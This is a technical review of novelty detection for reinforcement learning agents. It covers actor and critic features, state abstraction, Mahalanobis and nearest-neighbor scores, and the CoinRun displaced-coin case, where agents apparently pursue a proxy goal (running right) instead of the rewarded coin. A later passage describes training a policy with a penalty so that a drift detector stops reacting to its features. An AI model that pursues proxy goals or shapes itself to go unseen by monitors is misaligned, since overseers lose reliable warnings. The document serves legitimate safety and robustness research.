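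The smallest representation that still allows perfect play has two codes for the actor:

$$f_{\text{actor}}(o) = \begin{cases} z_{\text{accept}} & \text{if accepting is best} \\ z_{\text{reject}} & \text{if rejecting is best} \end{cases}$$

The critic needs one code for each possible value. If a correct decision earns 1 point and future points count in full, the value under perfect play is the number of parts left to inspect, so the critic's smallest representation is a counter. The counter doesn't record whether the current part is defective, because correctly rejecting a bad part earns as much as correctly accepting a good one.

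Suppose the lines in training had at most three parts.

| Change | Smallest actor representation | Smallest critic representation |
|---|---|---|
| A good part with a new shape | Gets one of the two familiar codes | Gets the code for a familiar count |
| A part with a new kind of defect | Gets one of the two familiar codes, even if the agent wrongly accepts it | Gets the code for a familiar count |
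| A line of five parts | Gets one of the two familiar codes | Has a value of 5, which may get a new code |
| Many more defective parts | Gets the reject code more often | Gets the same codes as before |

The new defect is the dangerous case. If the agent classifies the defective part as good, both networks produce the same codes as for a good part, so we can't detect the error from either one. Only the critic's codes could differ for the longer line, and whether they do depends on how the critic extrapolates, because training never included a value of 5.

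A higher rate of defects changes the distribution of the actor's codes, so the AUROC can rise above 0.5. If the share of rejected parts goes from 10% to 60%, a detector that scores every rejection as novel gets an AUROC of 0.75. But the detector is only flagging defective parts, and most of these may be of a kind that was common in training.

### Sufficient for what?

The theory of state abstraction extends this reasoning to other tasks. A state abstraction is a mapping that merges states an agent can treat alike. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) points out that a network's features can be viewed as such a mapping, with the remaining layers estimating values from the merged states.

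In *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, Walsh, Li and Littman describe five kinds of abstraction that differ in what they preserve. The table lists them from finest to coarsest.

| What the features preserve | When two states can share an embedding |
|---|---|
| Rewards and dynamics | Every action gives the same reward and leads to each group of merged states with the same probability |
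| Values under every policy | Every action has the same value, whatever policy the agent follows afterwards |
| Optimal values | Every action has the same value if the agent plays perfectly afterwards |
| Best action and its value | They have the same best action, with the same value |
| Best action | They have the same best action |

The finest of these is known as bisimulation. For any two merged states $s_1$ and $s_2$, every action $a$ and every group $G$ of merged states, it requires

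$$R(s_1,a) = R(s_2,a), \qquad \sum_{s' \in G} P(s' \mid s_1,a) = \sum_{s' \in G} P(s' \mid s_2,a)$$

where $R$ is the reward and $P$ is the probability of the next state.

Walsh and colleagues analyze a small grid world with four variables: horizontal position, vertical position, a color and a counter. The agent can move, raise the color or raise the counter. The penalty for raising the color is larger when the color is already high, while the penalty for raising the counter is always 1. Horizontal position alone determines the best action. To preserve the value of that action, the features must also include vertical position. To preserve the optimal values of all actions, they must also include the color, because it affects the penalty for an action that an optimal agent would never take.

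None of these three abstractions keeps the counter. Bisimulation could drop it too, because the counter doesn't affect reward. An unfamiliar counter value could therefore be undetectable at every level of the hierarchy. An unfamiliar color would be detectable only if the network has to use the features to estimate values for actions the agent doesn't take.

*Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models* (2026) describes bisimulation as one of the strictest forms of abstraction, but it still discards a great deal. In an example from *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (2019), it keeps the positions of dishes and how dirty they are, and ignores the wallpaper. A designer would want this, since new wallpaper is a nuisance change. *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction* (2022) gives a more worrying example, in which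 a robot learns to open door A and the abstraction leaves out door B. If someone later parks a cart behind door B so that it blocks door A when opened, the state of door B starts to matter to the task, but the features don't represent it.

The learning algorithm also affects how much the features need to contain. Walsh and colleagues report that Q-learning can settle on a bad policy if its features preserve only the best action, although methods that search for a policy directly may still work. This is a theoretical reason to expect a value network's features to contain more information than an actor's.

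However, the theory only establishes which states a network can merge without harming its performance. It doesn't establish that training will merge them, or where the network will map an observation that never occurred in training.

### Actor and critic features on Procgen

Garcin and colleagues trained PPO agents on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with randomly generated levels, to find out what information real networks keep. Each agent trained on 200 levels for 25 million steps. They compared agents whose actor and critic shared features with agents that had a separate network for each.

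They measured mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) - H(X,Y)$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If the 200 levels are equally common, an embedding that identifies the level exactly carries $\log_2 200 \approx 7.6$ bits of information about it. An embedding that only narrows the level down to half of the set carries 1 bit.

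The table gives the change in each quantity compared with the shared network.

| Information about | Separate actor | Separate critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| The return the agent will collect | +37% | +41% |
| The action taken between two successive embeddings | +23% | −48% |
| The link between successive embeddings | −96% | +324% |

On Procgen, the separate critic ended up with roughly a hundred times as much information linking successive states as the separate actor. This matches the assembly line example. A defect in the current part doesn't help predict the state of the next part, so the actor's successive codes are unrelated, while the critic's count is easy to predict because it falls by one at each step.

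The exact probabilities in the formula are unknown, so the researchers estimated mutual information from distances between 4,096 sampled time steps. To estimate information about the level, the method finds an embedding's third-closest neighbor from the same level, then counts how many embeddings from any level lie within that distance. If few of these come from other levels, the embedding carries a lot of information about the level. Such estimates are rough in high dimensions. Some estimates for the raw observations were too low, which made it look as if the network had kept more than 100% of the available information, so the researchers capped those percentages at 100%.

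Separating the networks also changes how the agent plays, and therefore which observations it collects. The actor's information about the return rose by 37%, but the share of the available information that it kept barely changed, from 89% to 90%, so the rise came mainly from more informative observations. This explanation doesn't apply to level identity, because the policy doesn't control which level it gets.

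The relevant quantity for novelty detection is $I(Z;N)$, where $Z$ is the embedding and $N$ indicates whether the observation is novel. It is zero exactly when novel and familiar embeddings have the same distribution, in which case every novelty score computed from $Z$ has an AUROC of 0.5. The Procgen measurements don't test this, because they describe differences among familiar states. A network's embeddings could distinguish all 200 training levels and still be the same for a new level as for level 17.

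These results suggest that if an actor's features carry little information about which familiar level it is in, they may also change less when a new level looks different. A critic's successive embeddings are closely linked, so a detector that compares them may have a better chance of detecting an abnormal jump. Garcin and colleagues did not test this directly, which would mean fitting the same score to both networks and comparing the AUROCs on the same changes.

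### What probes find in trained agents

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a known fact about the game, such as an object's position, from the agent's frozen features. If it succeeds, the features contain that fact in an easily readable form.

The amount of information that probes can recover from trained agents varies widely. *Unsupervised State Representation Learning in Atari* (2019) reports that probes on PPO agents trained for 50 million frames did poorly compared with probes on other representations, but calls this preliminary. *Sliding Puzzles Gym* (2024) used probes to predict the arrangement of the tiles from the features of agents that solved sliding-tile puzzles made from pictures. Probe accuracy was lower for agents trained on more pictures. For one method, it dropped from 94% with 5 pictures to 75% with 10.

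These agents lost some information about the arrangement as well as the picture, and they did worse at the task. In theory, training on more pictures should teach a network to ignore the picture and keep the arrangement. State abstraction describes what an ideal agent needs, but a real agent may fail to learn features that would help it. A novelty detector that uses the real agent's features can then miss task-relevant changes that a better agent's features would reveal.

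Other agents encode much more than their next action. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Linear probes decoded a plan from the agent's final layer, showing which squares it would step onto and which way it would push the boxes. Comparison probes received the raw observation instead, to check that the plan came from the agent's features and wasn't computed by the probes. If the agent had encoded only the minimum information needed to choose its next action, the probes could not have decoded a plan.

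Information that a probe can recover from an embedding may still have little effect on a novelty score. A probe learns from labelled examples which direction in the embedding matters, so it can use a direction with very little variation. A nearest-neighbor score has no labels and gives such a direction almost no weight. A failed probe is also weak evidence that the information is missing, since the network may encode it nonlinearly.

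### When the features use few directions

An embedding of 512 activations can hold much less information than its size suggests. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured how many directions value networks really use. They put the embeddings of many states into a matrix and computed its singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, which give the strength of each direction. The effective rank is the smallest number of directions that make up 99% of the total:

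$$\text{srank} = \min\Bigl\{k : \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{d}\sigma_i} \ge 0.99\Bigr\}$$

With singular values of 90, 9, 0.6 and 0.4, the effective rank is 2.

For Q-networks trained on fixed recordings of Atari games, the final effective rank was often between 20 and 100 out of 512. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to bootstrapping, which means training a value network on targets that contain its own earlier estimates. In a grid world, the rank didn't collapse when they trained the network on observed returns instead. Restarting the network from scratch before each round of fitting didn't prevent the collapse, so a bad starting point wasn't the cause.

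A later survey, *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), notes that the rank also depends on choices such as the learning rate and activation function, although a collapse to a very small rank reliably identifies agents that have failed to fit their task. The Atari figures may not be typical of all agents, especially policy networks.

Low rank makes the Mahalanobis score fragile, because the score divides by the variance in each direction. Suppose the true variance in one direction is 0.000001, which is a standard deviation of 0.001. A novel state that lies 0.01 from the mean along this direction adds 100 to the score, which is enough to exceed the threshold of 67.5 that Zhang and colleagues used. But if the detector underestimates the variance as 0.00000001, a familiar state only one standard deviation from the mean also adds 100. If the training embeddings don't vary at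 all in some direction, the estimated covariance matrix has no inverse and the score is undefined.

Shrinkage, the usual remedy, adds a small constant to every variance. With a constant of 0.01, the familiar state contributes only 0.0001 to the score, so the false alarm disappears, but the novel state now contributes only about 0.01, so the detector misses it.

Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, make this argument in general form for image classifiers trained on a single kind of image, such as satellite photographs. If familiar and novel embeddings both have only small components outside the main directions, shrinkage limits what the Mahalanobis score can gain from those components, and they barely affect nearest-neighbor distance.

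Novel embeddings need not have the same low rank as familiar ones. In the team's tests of ordinary classifiers, the embeddings of novel images extended further outside the main directions on average than those of familiar images in 38 of 40 data splits, so some information about novelty remained, though it was faint.

### Irrelevant information that survives

Training on a narrow range of data encourages a network to discard whatever stays constant. *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) proves an extreme version of this for classifiers. If all the training images come from one domain, and the network keeps as little information as possible while still predicting the labels, its features contain no information about the domain. For example, a network that diagnoses X-rays doesn't need to encode that its input is an X-ray. The paper reports that classifiers trained on medical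 images were bad at recognizing handwritten digits as novel. When one type of error was held at 5%, the other was 53%.

The theorem applies only to maximally compressed features, and the paper acknowledges that real training may not compress them fully. The Atari agents are good evidence that it doesn't. The Breakout agent trained only on Breakout, yet the robust Mahalanobis score flagged Asterix frames far more often than Breakout frames. On Procgen, Garcin and colleagues found that the separate actor kept about 52% of the available information about the training level, although the smallest sufficient actor would usually need very little. The shared network kept 65% and the separate critic 88%. With a variant of PPO that also trains the actor's features to predict values, separating the networks raised the actor's share from 70% to about 76%.

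Kamoi and Kobayashi show in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* that information that contributes little to classification can help a detector. They split an image classifier's 512-dimensional features into principal components. A classifier that used only the first nine components was 94.1% accurate, while one that used the other 503 was 20.5% accurate. However, novel images varied more along those 503 components than familiar images did.

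Irrelevant information survives because ordinary training does not directly penalize keeping it. In Sedlmeier and colleagues' grid, for example, the task never updated the weights for the unused goal squares. Suppose such a weight $w$ starts at 0.3. When its input first becomes 1, the unit's activation shifts by 0.3. If the training program also shrinks every weight by 0.01% per update, $w$ falls to about 0.002 after 50,000 updates and the shift nearly vanishes. A setting that nobody chose with novelty detection in mind can therefore make the same novelty visible in one agent and invisible in another that plays equally well.

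This weakens the main argument for using the agent's own features, that training filters out nuisance changes. If a detector works because the filtering was incomplete, its alarms may have little to do with the task. Thorough filtering reduces false alarms, but the detector will also miss any change in something that didn't matter during training and matters now. The displaced coin may be an example of such a change.

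### Noticing what is missing

Even when a novel object affects the embedding, the network may have no feature that responds to it specifically. Dietterich and Guyer's familiarity hypothesis, developed for image classifiers, is that networks detect novelty mainly through the absence of familiar features. A classifier trained on cats and trucks has features for fur and wheels. A teapot activates few of them, and this weak response indicates that it is novel. In one of their tests, about 10 features on average responded strongly to a familiar object and about 6 to a novel one.

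The hypothesis predicts two kinds of mistake. If something partly hides a familiar object, some of the object's usual features disappear and the detector raises a false alarm. If a novel object appears beside a familiar one, all the familiar features are present, so the detector may not flag the novel one.

Nobody seems to have tested the hypothesis directly on reinforcement learning agents, but if it holds, it would affect the scores described earlier. It suggests that many novel states activate few features, which can make the dropout score misleadingly low. Scaling embeddings to length 1 before a nearest-neighbor search would discard the drop in overall activation but keep any change in which features are active.

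The absence of familiar features is probably weaker evidence of novelty in a game than in a photograph of one object. CoinRun frames with several objects and frames with only empty ground are both common in training. If the network has no features for a new type of enemy, a frame with that enemy on bare ground may produce nearly the same embedding as bare ground alone. If the frame also contains a familiar buzzsaw, the embedding may look like that of an ordinary frame with a buzzsaw. In both cases, the familiar features expected in an ordinary frame are still present.

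## Why did a CoinRun agent's features miss the displaced coin?

Moving the coin to the middle of a CoinRun level is a subtler change than adding a new type of enemy, because the agent saw thousands of coins in training and only the position is new. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) used this change to show how an agent can keep its skills and still fail its task.

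### Running past the coin

The researchers trained PPO agents on 100,000 randomly generated levels for 200 million time steps. The coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. Touching it earned 10 points and ended the episode. At test time, the researchers put the coin in a random place that the agent could reach. The agents still dodged enemies and obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

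The CoinRun agent's behavior is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent in a new environment but pursues a goal other than the one its designers rewarded. In a capability failure, by contrast, the agent dies or gets stuck. "Run to the right" and "get the coin" earned the same reward in training, so the reward didn't favor either rule.

The actor and the critic seem to have learned different substitutes for the coin. When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. The critic's value estimate was highest when the agent was touching the wall, before it passed through.

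More varied training largely fixes the problem. Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failures. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to collect them wherever they appeared. But this fix requires the designer to know in advance that coins might move. Shah and colleagues call anticipating every relevant kind of variety a core difficulty, and a novelty detector is meant for changes that nobody anticipated.

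### Asking an expert for help

Trinh and colleagues tested whether such a detector could help the agent. They trained one PPO agent on ordinary levels and a second, the expert, on levels with moved coins. When the detector's score for the first agent crossed a threshold, the expert chose the action for that one time step. The researchers ran each method on 1,000 test levels and plotted the average reward against the share of steps on which the agent requested help. Requests carried no penalty, but the plot shows which method earns more reward at the same request rate.

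Five of the scores came from the agent's action distribution. Two used the highest action probability and the highest logit, which is the weighted sum of features before normalization. Two more used the probability and the logit of the action the agent had sampled. The fifth was the entropy of the distribution:

$$H(o) = -\sum_c \pi(c \mid o)\,\log \pi(c \mid o)$$

The agent requested help when its entropy was high or one of the other four scores was low. For example, setting the threshold at the 20th percentile of the highest probabilities in training led to requests on about 20% of steps.

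The agent earned more with help than without it, whichever of the five scores was used, and the differences between scores were not significant. But it rarely requested help when it met the coin. Most requests came at the right-hand wall, after it had missed the coin.

An action-based score can easily miss a coin because it measures how decisive the policy is, not how familiar the observation is. If the policy runs right with 97% probability both on bare ground and beside a coin, and splits the remaining 3% the same way, the entropy is identical in both cases, even if the agent's features clearly register the coin.

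In training, the episode ended when the agent touched the coin beside the wall, so the agent never learned what to do after that point. Its action probabilities could therefore be uncertain at the wall even if its features contained nothing about coins. This is a simpler explanation for why the agent requests help there than Trinh and colleagues' suggestion that it detects that the coin is missing.

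The agent also spends a lot of time at the wall. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018), which introduced the game, reports that a level ends after 1,000 steps if the agent neither dies nor gets the coin. An agent that reaches the wall after 100 steps and stays there spends 90% of the episode there, so most requests would occur at the wall even if their timing were random. Comparing the number of requests per step at the wall and elsewhere would be more informative than reporting where most requests occurred.

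### Deep SVDD and random requests

The researchers then tried Deep SVDD, hoping it would flag the coin as soon as it came into view. They fitted one version to raw images and another to the agent's penultimate features. The agent earned clearly more reward with the feature version than with the image version, which barely beat the action-based scores. The researchers suggest that the raw images did poorly because a coin takes up few pixels compared with the background, the ground and the monsters.

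However, neither version beat requesting help at random, with a fixed probability at every step. Random requests did significantly better than the action-based scores and about as well as Deep SVDD on features.

Random requests work because some of them come early enough. If the coin is within easy reach for $k$ steps and the agent requests help with probability $p$ at each, the chance of at least one request in that time is

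$$1-(1-p)^k$$

With $p = 0.1$ and $k = 10$, this is about 65%, though one expert action may not be enough to get the coin. A score that triggers requests only at the wall cannot help in those ten steps. Even if the expert later turns the agent around at the wall, the score may fall as soon as the agent leaves, and the original policy then takes over and runs right again.

Requesting help at random has an AUROC of 0.5 by construction. Deep SVDD earned a similar reward, but its AUROC on displaced coins could still be higher or lower than 0.5, because reward also depends on whether help arrived where it was useful. Trinh and colleagues found more direct evidence against the detector. Its requests were spread throughout the level and did not correlate with the appearance of a coin in mid-level.

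Random requests were also a strong baseline in the later benchmark by Danesh and colleagues, but its CoinRun test changed the difficulty of the levels, not the position of the coin.

### Two request policies trained on the test levels

To find out how much better a request strategy could be, Trinh and colleagues used PPO to train two reference policies on the levels with moved coins. At each step, each policy chose between the original agent's action and the expert's, one using the raw image and the other using the original agent's penultimate-layer features. Neither is a realistic detector, since an engineer can't normally train on the novel environment in advance.

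Both reference policies earned far more than any of the detectors or random requests, and even more than the expert playing alone. But they requested help at different times:

| Input to the reference policy | Requests when the coin is present | Requests when the coin is absent |
|---|---|---|
| Raw image | 11.4% of steps | 0% of steps |
| Agent's penultimate features | 6.1% of steps | 13.4% of steps |

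The image-based policy clearly used the coin. The feature-based policy tended to request help near ledges, where the agent has to decide whether to jump and how far. Coins were often on ledges in the test levels, so this was a good strategy for a policy that had no information about coins.

Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features "do not capture the coin's existence" and that this limits any detector built on them. But the feature-based policy earned a high reward, which shows that the features contained enough information to make requests very useful. The unsupervised detectors failed to use that information, so missing coin information can't be the only reason they did poorly.

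### How much can the requests reveal?

The claim about the features is an inference from the choices of a policy that used them. Let $Z$ be the features, $C$ whether a coin is present, and $A$ whether the policy requests help. The policy chooses $A$ using only $Z$, so the requests can't carry more information about the coin than the features do:

$$I(A;C) \le I(Z;C)$$

This gives a lower bound on the coin information in the features, but no upper bound. The image-based policy shows how far below the true amount the lower bound can be. If half the frames contain a visible coin, an image carries a full bit of information about whether a coin is present, but help requests at rates of 11.4% and 0% carry only about 0.06 bits. The policy has no reason to request help every time it sees a coin, because the original agent can often continue safely without it.

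The feature-based policy's request rates of 6.1% and 13.4% give about 0.01 bits of information about the coin. This small figure can't establish that the features lack information about the coin, because the image-based policy's requests contained only 6% of the information that was plainly visible in the image.

Unless the gap between 6.1% and 13.4% is due to chance, the features must differ somehow between frames with a coin and frames without one. But the coin needn't be the cause, since frames without one might show more ledges that require a difficult jump.

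PPO also doesn't always find the best use of its input. Requesting help at ledges already earned a high reward, so PPO may have settled on that rule without finding a faint or nonlinear coin signal. Still, both policies had the same incentive to use the coin and only the image-based one did, so the coin was probably at least hard to extract from this agent's penultimate features.

### Does the coin affect the agent's behavior?

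Another approach is to check whether the agent acts differently when a displaced coin is in view. If it does, the coin must have changed the embedding. But a coin can also change the embedding without affecting the agent's actions.

Even an agent that ignores coins will sometimes collect one by accident. Langosco and colleagues therefore estimated how often such an agent would collect an invisible coin. Agents trained with the coin always at the end missed the displaced coin less often than this estimate predicts, which suggests the coin had some influence on them.

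Shah and colleagues found no sign of such an influence. They tested their agents on the same kind of level with the coin visible or invisible, changing nothing else, and the average reward was nearly identical. However, they used a different training algorithm, V-MPO, and a network with memory, so their result doesn't rule out a small effect in the PPO agents.

A third test came from Aligned AI, a company that was promoting its own solution to the problem. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) report in *CoinRun* that a standard agent got the displaced coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels. A scripted policy that chose randomly among running right, jumping right, and moving down and right got it in 55.50%. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent may have done better just because it avoids monsters and lava and gets stuck less often, which is plausible because a player that dies early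 reaches fewer coins. In one of their examples, the agent keeps jumping against the right wall with the coin visible behind it.

Langosco and colleagues also compared the critic's value estimates on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level, but the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. The actor and critic shared convolutional layers. The result suggests that any coin signal in those layers had little effect on the value output, but it doesn't rule out such a signal.

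Together, these tests suggest that a displaced coin has little or no effect on the networks' outputs. But a detector reads the features, not the outputs, and the features could still contain information about the displacement.

### Coin features in the middle of the network

Hilton and colleagues found the coin feature in the third convolutional layer of an agent trained with the coin always at the end of the level. Activating the feature usually raised the agent's value estimate. When other researchers ran this published network on levels with moved coins, it too ran past the coins unless it hit them by accident. An agent can therefore have a coin feature and still not go after displaced coins.

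This doesn't contradict Trinh and colleagues, who read a much later layer of a different network. In the network that Hilton and colleagues studied, the penultimate layer comes four layers after the one with the coin feature, and the coin signal could weaken or mix with other signals before reaching it.

The position of the coin on the screen may matter as well. The agent is always at the center of the image and the coin was always at the right end of the level in training, so the coin never appeared in the left half of the image. It first appears there when the agent has run past a displaced coin. The fully connected layers have separate weights for each position, so coins never helped train the weights for that half. The coin might be easier to detect after the agent has already missed it.

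In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined one of the maze agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese. In training, the cheese was always within a 5-by-5 area in the top right corner. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the corner instead.

About halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels tracked the position of the cheese. To check that the agent used them, Mini and colleagues replaced these channels' activations in each of 200 mazes with those from another maze. The agent's most likely action at a key junction changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. Raising one of the 32,768 activations often sent the agent to a different part of the maze.

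So an agent can run past its goal in some mazes and still encode the goal's position. But encoding that position was more useful to this agent than to the CoinRun agent, because the cheese moved around within the corner during training and the agent had to find it there. The agent also reached the cheese in 71.4% of the test mazes that the team analyzed, so it didn't ignore cheese altogether.

### A familiar object in an unfamiliar place

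A detector can also miss a displaced coin even when the features encode it well. In training, the coin and the end wall come into view at almost the same time, so the network can rely on either one. Hilton and colleagues illustrate this with a value estimate that should rise by 2% at the end of the level. The network could add 1% for the coin and 1% for the wall, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall.

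The same ambiguity affects novelty scores. Suppose one activation in the embedding is

$$e = a \cdot \text{coin} + (1-a)\cdot \text{wall}$$

where "coin" and "wall" are 1 if the object is visible and 0 otherwise. On training frames, $e$ is 0 on ordinary ground and 1 at the end of the level, whatever the value of $a$. A coin without a wall gives $e = a$.

| Weight on the coin, $a$ | Activation for a displaced coin | Closest match in training |
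|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Ordinary ground |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | None |
| 1 | 1 | The end of a level |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | None |

A nearest-neighbor score could flag the coin when $a$ is 0.5 or 1.5, but not when it is 0 or 1. With $a = 0$, the network has no information about the coin, which is what Trinh and colleagues propose. With $a = 1$, the activation encodes exactly whether a coin is present, but the detector already has that value from the end of every training level. The frame is unusual because the wall is missing, and this activation doesn't encode the wall.

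Both cases would explain why Deep SVDD's requests didn't track the coin, but the feature-based reference policy helps distinguish them. If $a$ had been 1, this policy could have learned to request help whenever the activation was high, much as the image-based policy did with the coin itself. A weight near 0 better explains the feature-based policy's preference for ledges, at least in this agent.

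*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) provides some evidence on why training might leave the weight near 0. Brown and Young trained maze agents to find one colored shape and then another, and tested which objects they went to when given a choice. If the second goal shared a feature with the first, such as color, agents came to value the second goal's new feature much less than they would have otherwise. Brown and Young relate this to gradient starvation, in which a dominant feature suppresses the learning of others. Something similar could happen in CoinRun. Once running right reliably earns the reward, little error is left to train a coin feature.

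### A direct test

A linear probe on the penultimate features would test the claim about the coin much more directly than a request policy, but nobody seems to have published one for an agent that runs past displaced coins. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses maps of influential pixels to study five CoinRun agents, but each trained on only 10 levels, so they are a poor guide to agents trained on 100,000. Hilton and colleagues found that even an agent trained on 100 levels seemed to have memorized how many steps were left, and its features focused on irrelevant background objects.

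The test could use pairs of frames that differ only in the coin. The researcher copies a frame with a displaced coin, erases the coin from the copy, and runs both through the frozen network. The researcher trains the probe on some levels to tell which embeddings came from frames with a coin, then measures its accuracy on other levels, where chance is 50%. Each ledge appears once with the coin and once without, so the probe can't succeed by detecting ledges.

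Probing several layers would show where the coin signal fades. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* used separate probes for each of the Sokoban agent's three layers, training them on 3,000 episodes and testing them on another 1,000.

A successful probe wouldn't show that the network uses the information the probe finds. Zhang (2026) tested for this in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* by shifting the hidden activations of networks that simulate Breakout and Pong along the directions found by probes. The networks' predictions changed accordingly. The same kind of edit in a CoinRun agent would show whether its coin signal influences its actions.

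The researcher would also compute the novelty score for both frames in each pair. If the probe detects the coin but the scores barely differ, the features contain the information and the engineer needs a better score. If the probe succeeds only at an earlier layer, the detector should read that layer instead. If linear and nonlinear probes fail at every layer, the agent's features are probably unsuitable for detecting the coin.

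## How do the scores respond to changes that do not affect the task?

The agent's features may fail to reflect a change that matters to the task, such as a displaced coin. Conversely, new wallpaper, dimmer light or a shifted camera can move the embedding and raise the novelty score even though the best action is the same as before. The higher score is a false alarm only if the agent still performs well.

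### Why an embedding moves or stays still

A network can learn to ignore variation in its training data that doesn't affect the correct action. *DMC-VB* (2024), a benchmark of recordings from simulated robots, includes versions with changing backgrounds and body colors. Features trained to predict the recorded actions left out both. The image was hard to reconstruct from these features, but the robot's true state was easy to recover, and policies that used them kept high rewards on several tasks despite the changes. A detector that reads such features should not flag a change of background as novel, at least within the range covered in training.

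If a feature irrelevant to the task never varies in training, training does not push the network to ignore it. The feature's effect on the embedding may be left over from the random initial weights, as with the unused goal squares in Sedlmeier and colleagues' grid.

The network may also use the nuisance because it happened to correlate with success in training. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (Majumdar, 2025) gives a small classification example with two inputs. The first input predicts the label correctly 75% of the time in both training and the test. The second is right 85% of the time on average in training, but only 10% of the time in the test. A network trained to minimize errors learned to rely on the second input and failed the test.

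A network's features can follow a misleading cue even when that cue predicts no better than the relevant one. In Majumdar's version with colored handwritten digits, a rule based on color and a rule based on shape would each have been right 75% of the time in training. The ordinary network's features clustered by color, probably because color is easier to learn.

The same thing could happen in a platform game if all the dangerous levels had red backgrounds. The agent might learn to slow down when it sees red. Repainting a dangerous level blue would then be a nuisance change, because the best action would still be to slow down. But the new color would move the embedding and mislead the agent.

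### A small color shift can outweigh a large task shift

How strongly a detector responds also depends on the score. The Mahalanobis score magnifies shifts in feature directions that barely varied in training, and a change that does not affect the task, such as a new coat of paint, may cause such a shift.

Suppose an agent's embedding has two independent coordinates, both with mean 0. The first reflects the width of the next gap and has a standard deviation of 2. The second responds slightly to the color of the floor, which varied little during training, and has a standard deviation of 0.05. Repainting the floor shifts the second coordinate by 0.2, while a much wider gap shifts the first by 4.

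| Change | Ordinary distance from the mean | Squared Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Repainted floor | 0.2 | $0.2^2/0.05^2 = 16$ |
| Wider gap | 4 | $4^2/2^2 = 4$ |

The 5% threshold for two dimensions is 5.99, so the detector flags the paint but not the gap. If the agent uses the sum of the two coordinates to decide when to jump, the gap affects that decision 20 times as much as the paint. A nearest-neighbor score without rescaling would probably rank the two changes in the opposite order.

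Shrinkage can reverse the order for the Mahalanobis score too. *Think Fast, Plan Selectively* (2026), which uses the score to decide when a slower planner should assist a fast policy, adds 0.01 to every variance. With that constant, the repainted floor scores $0.04/0.0125 = 3.2$ and the wider gap scores $16/4.01$, or about 4. Scores for familiar inputs also fall, so the engineer would have to reset the threshold.

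Another option is to fit the detector to recordings with floors of many colors, without changing the agent. If the second coordinate then has a standard deviation of 0.2, the repainted floor scores only 1. But the policy hasn't changed, so the low score doesn't mean the agent can handle the new color.

### A robot that learned the color of the table

Majumdar's main example is a simulated robot that must pick up a red block and place it in a bowl. The robot learned by imitating 300 demonstrations, and the colors of the table and bowl changed slightly after the 100th and 200th. At test time, the table was a much brighter green than any in training, and the bowl was also a new color. Neither change affects where the robot should pick up or place the block.

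A sequential detector looked for the change by reading the training images in order. For each image, it measured the distance from the image's features to their nearest neighbor among those seen so far, then ranked this distance among the earlier ones. If the data come from one unchanging distribution, every rank is equally likely. The detector bet against the hypothesis of an unchanging distribution, and its capital grew when the ranks were uneven.

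A simple bet of this kind multiplies the capital by 1.5 when the new distance is in the upper half of those so far, and by 0.5 otherwise. If nothing has changed, the two outcomes are equally likely and the capital stays the same on average. Capital that starts at 1 then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. When the table changes color, the next few images may lie far from all earlier ones. Eight distances in a row from the upper half would raise the capital to about 26 and trigger the alarm.

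Majumdar's detector reacted strongly soon after the first change of color, both on raw images and on the features of the standard policy. So the policy's features still encoded color. To hide the drift, Majumdar trained a second policy with a penalty on the detector's capital $S_t$, computed on that policy's own features:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t + \lambda\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} S_t$$

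Here $\ell_t$ is the usual imitation error on demonstration $t$ and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. As expected, the detector did not react to the new features, because training penalized that reaction. The more informative result is that the second policy kept working with the new colors, while the standard policy's success rate dropped sharply.

The alarm on the standard policy's features is hard to classify as true or false. It came during training, in conditions that the policy handled almost perfectly, so it was false if judged by performance at the time. But it revealed a sensitivity to color that caused failures when the colors changed more.

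The robot used separate networks for picking and placing. The new colors did not harm the picking network, which only had to find a red block. An alarm triggered by the new table could therefore be useful for the placing network but needless for the picking network.

A detector that raises no alarm doesn't prove that a policy is robust either. In another of Majumdar's examples, the bowl in training is always low in green and high in blue, and the table is always high in green and low in blue. A rule that looks for low green and high blue would ignore the small drift in training, and features based on it would look stable. If the table and bowl then roughly swap colors, the rule labels the table as the bowl. A detector that received only the rule's output would get two familiar codes, so it would not flag the change.

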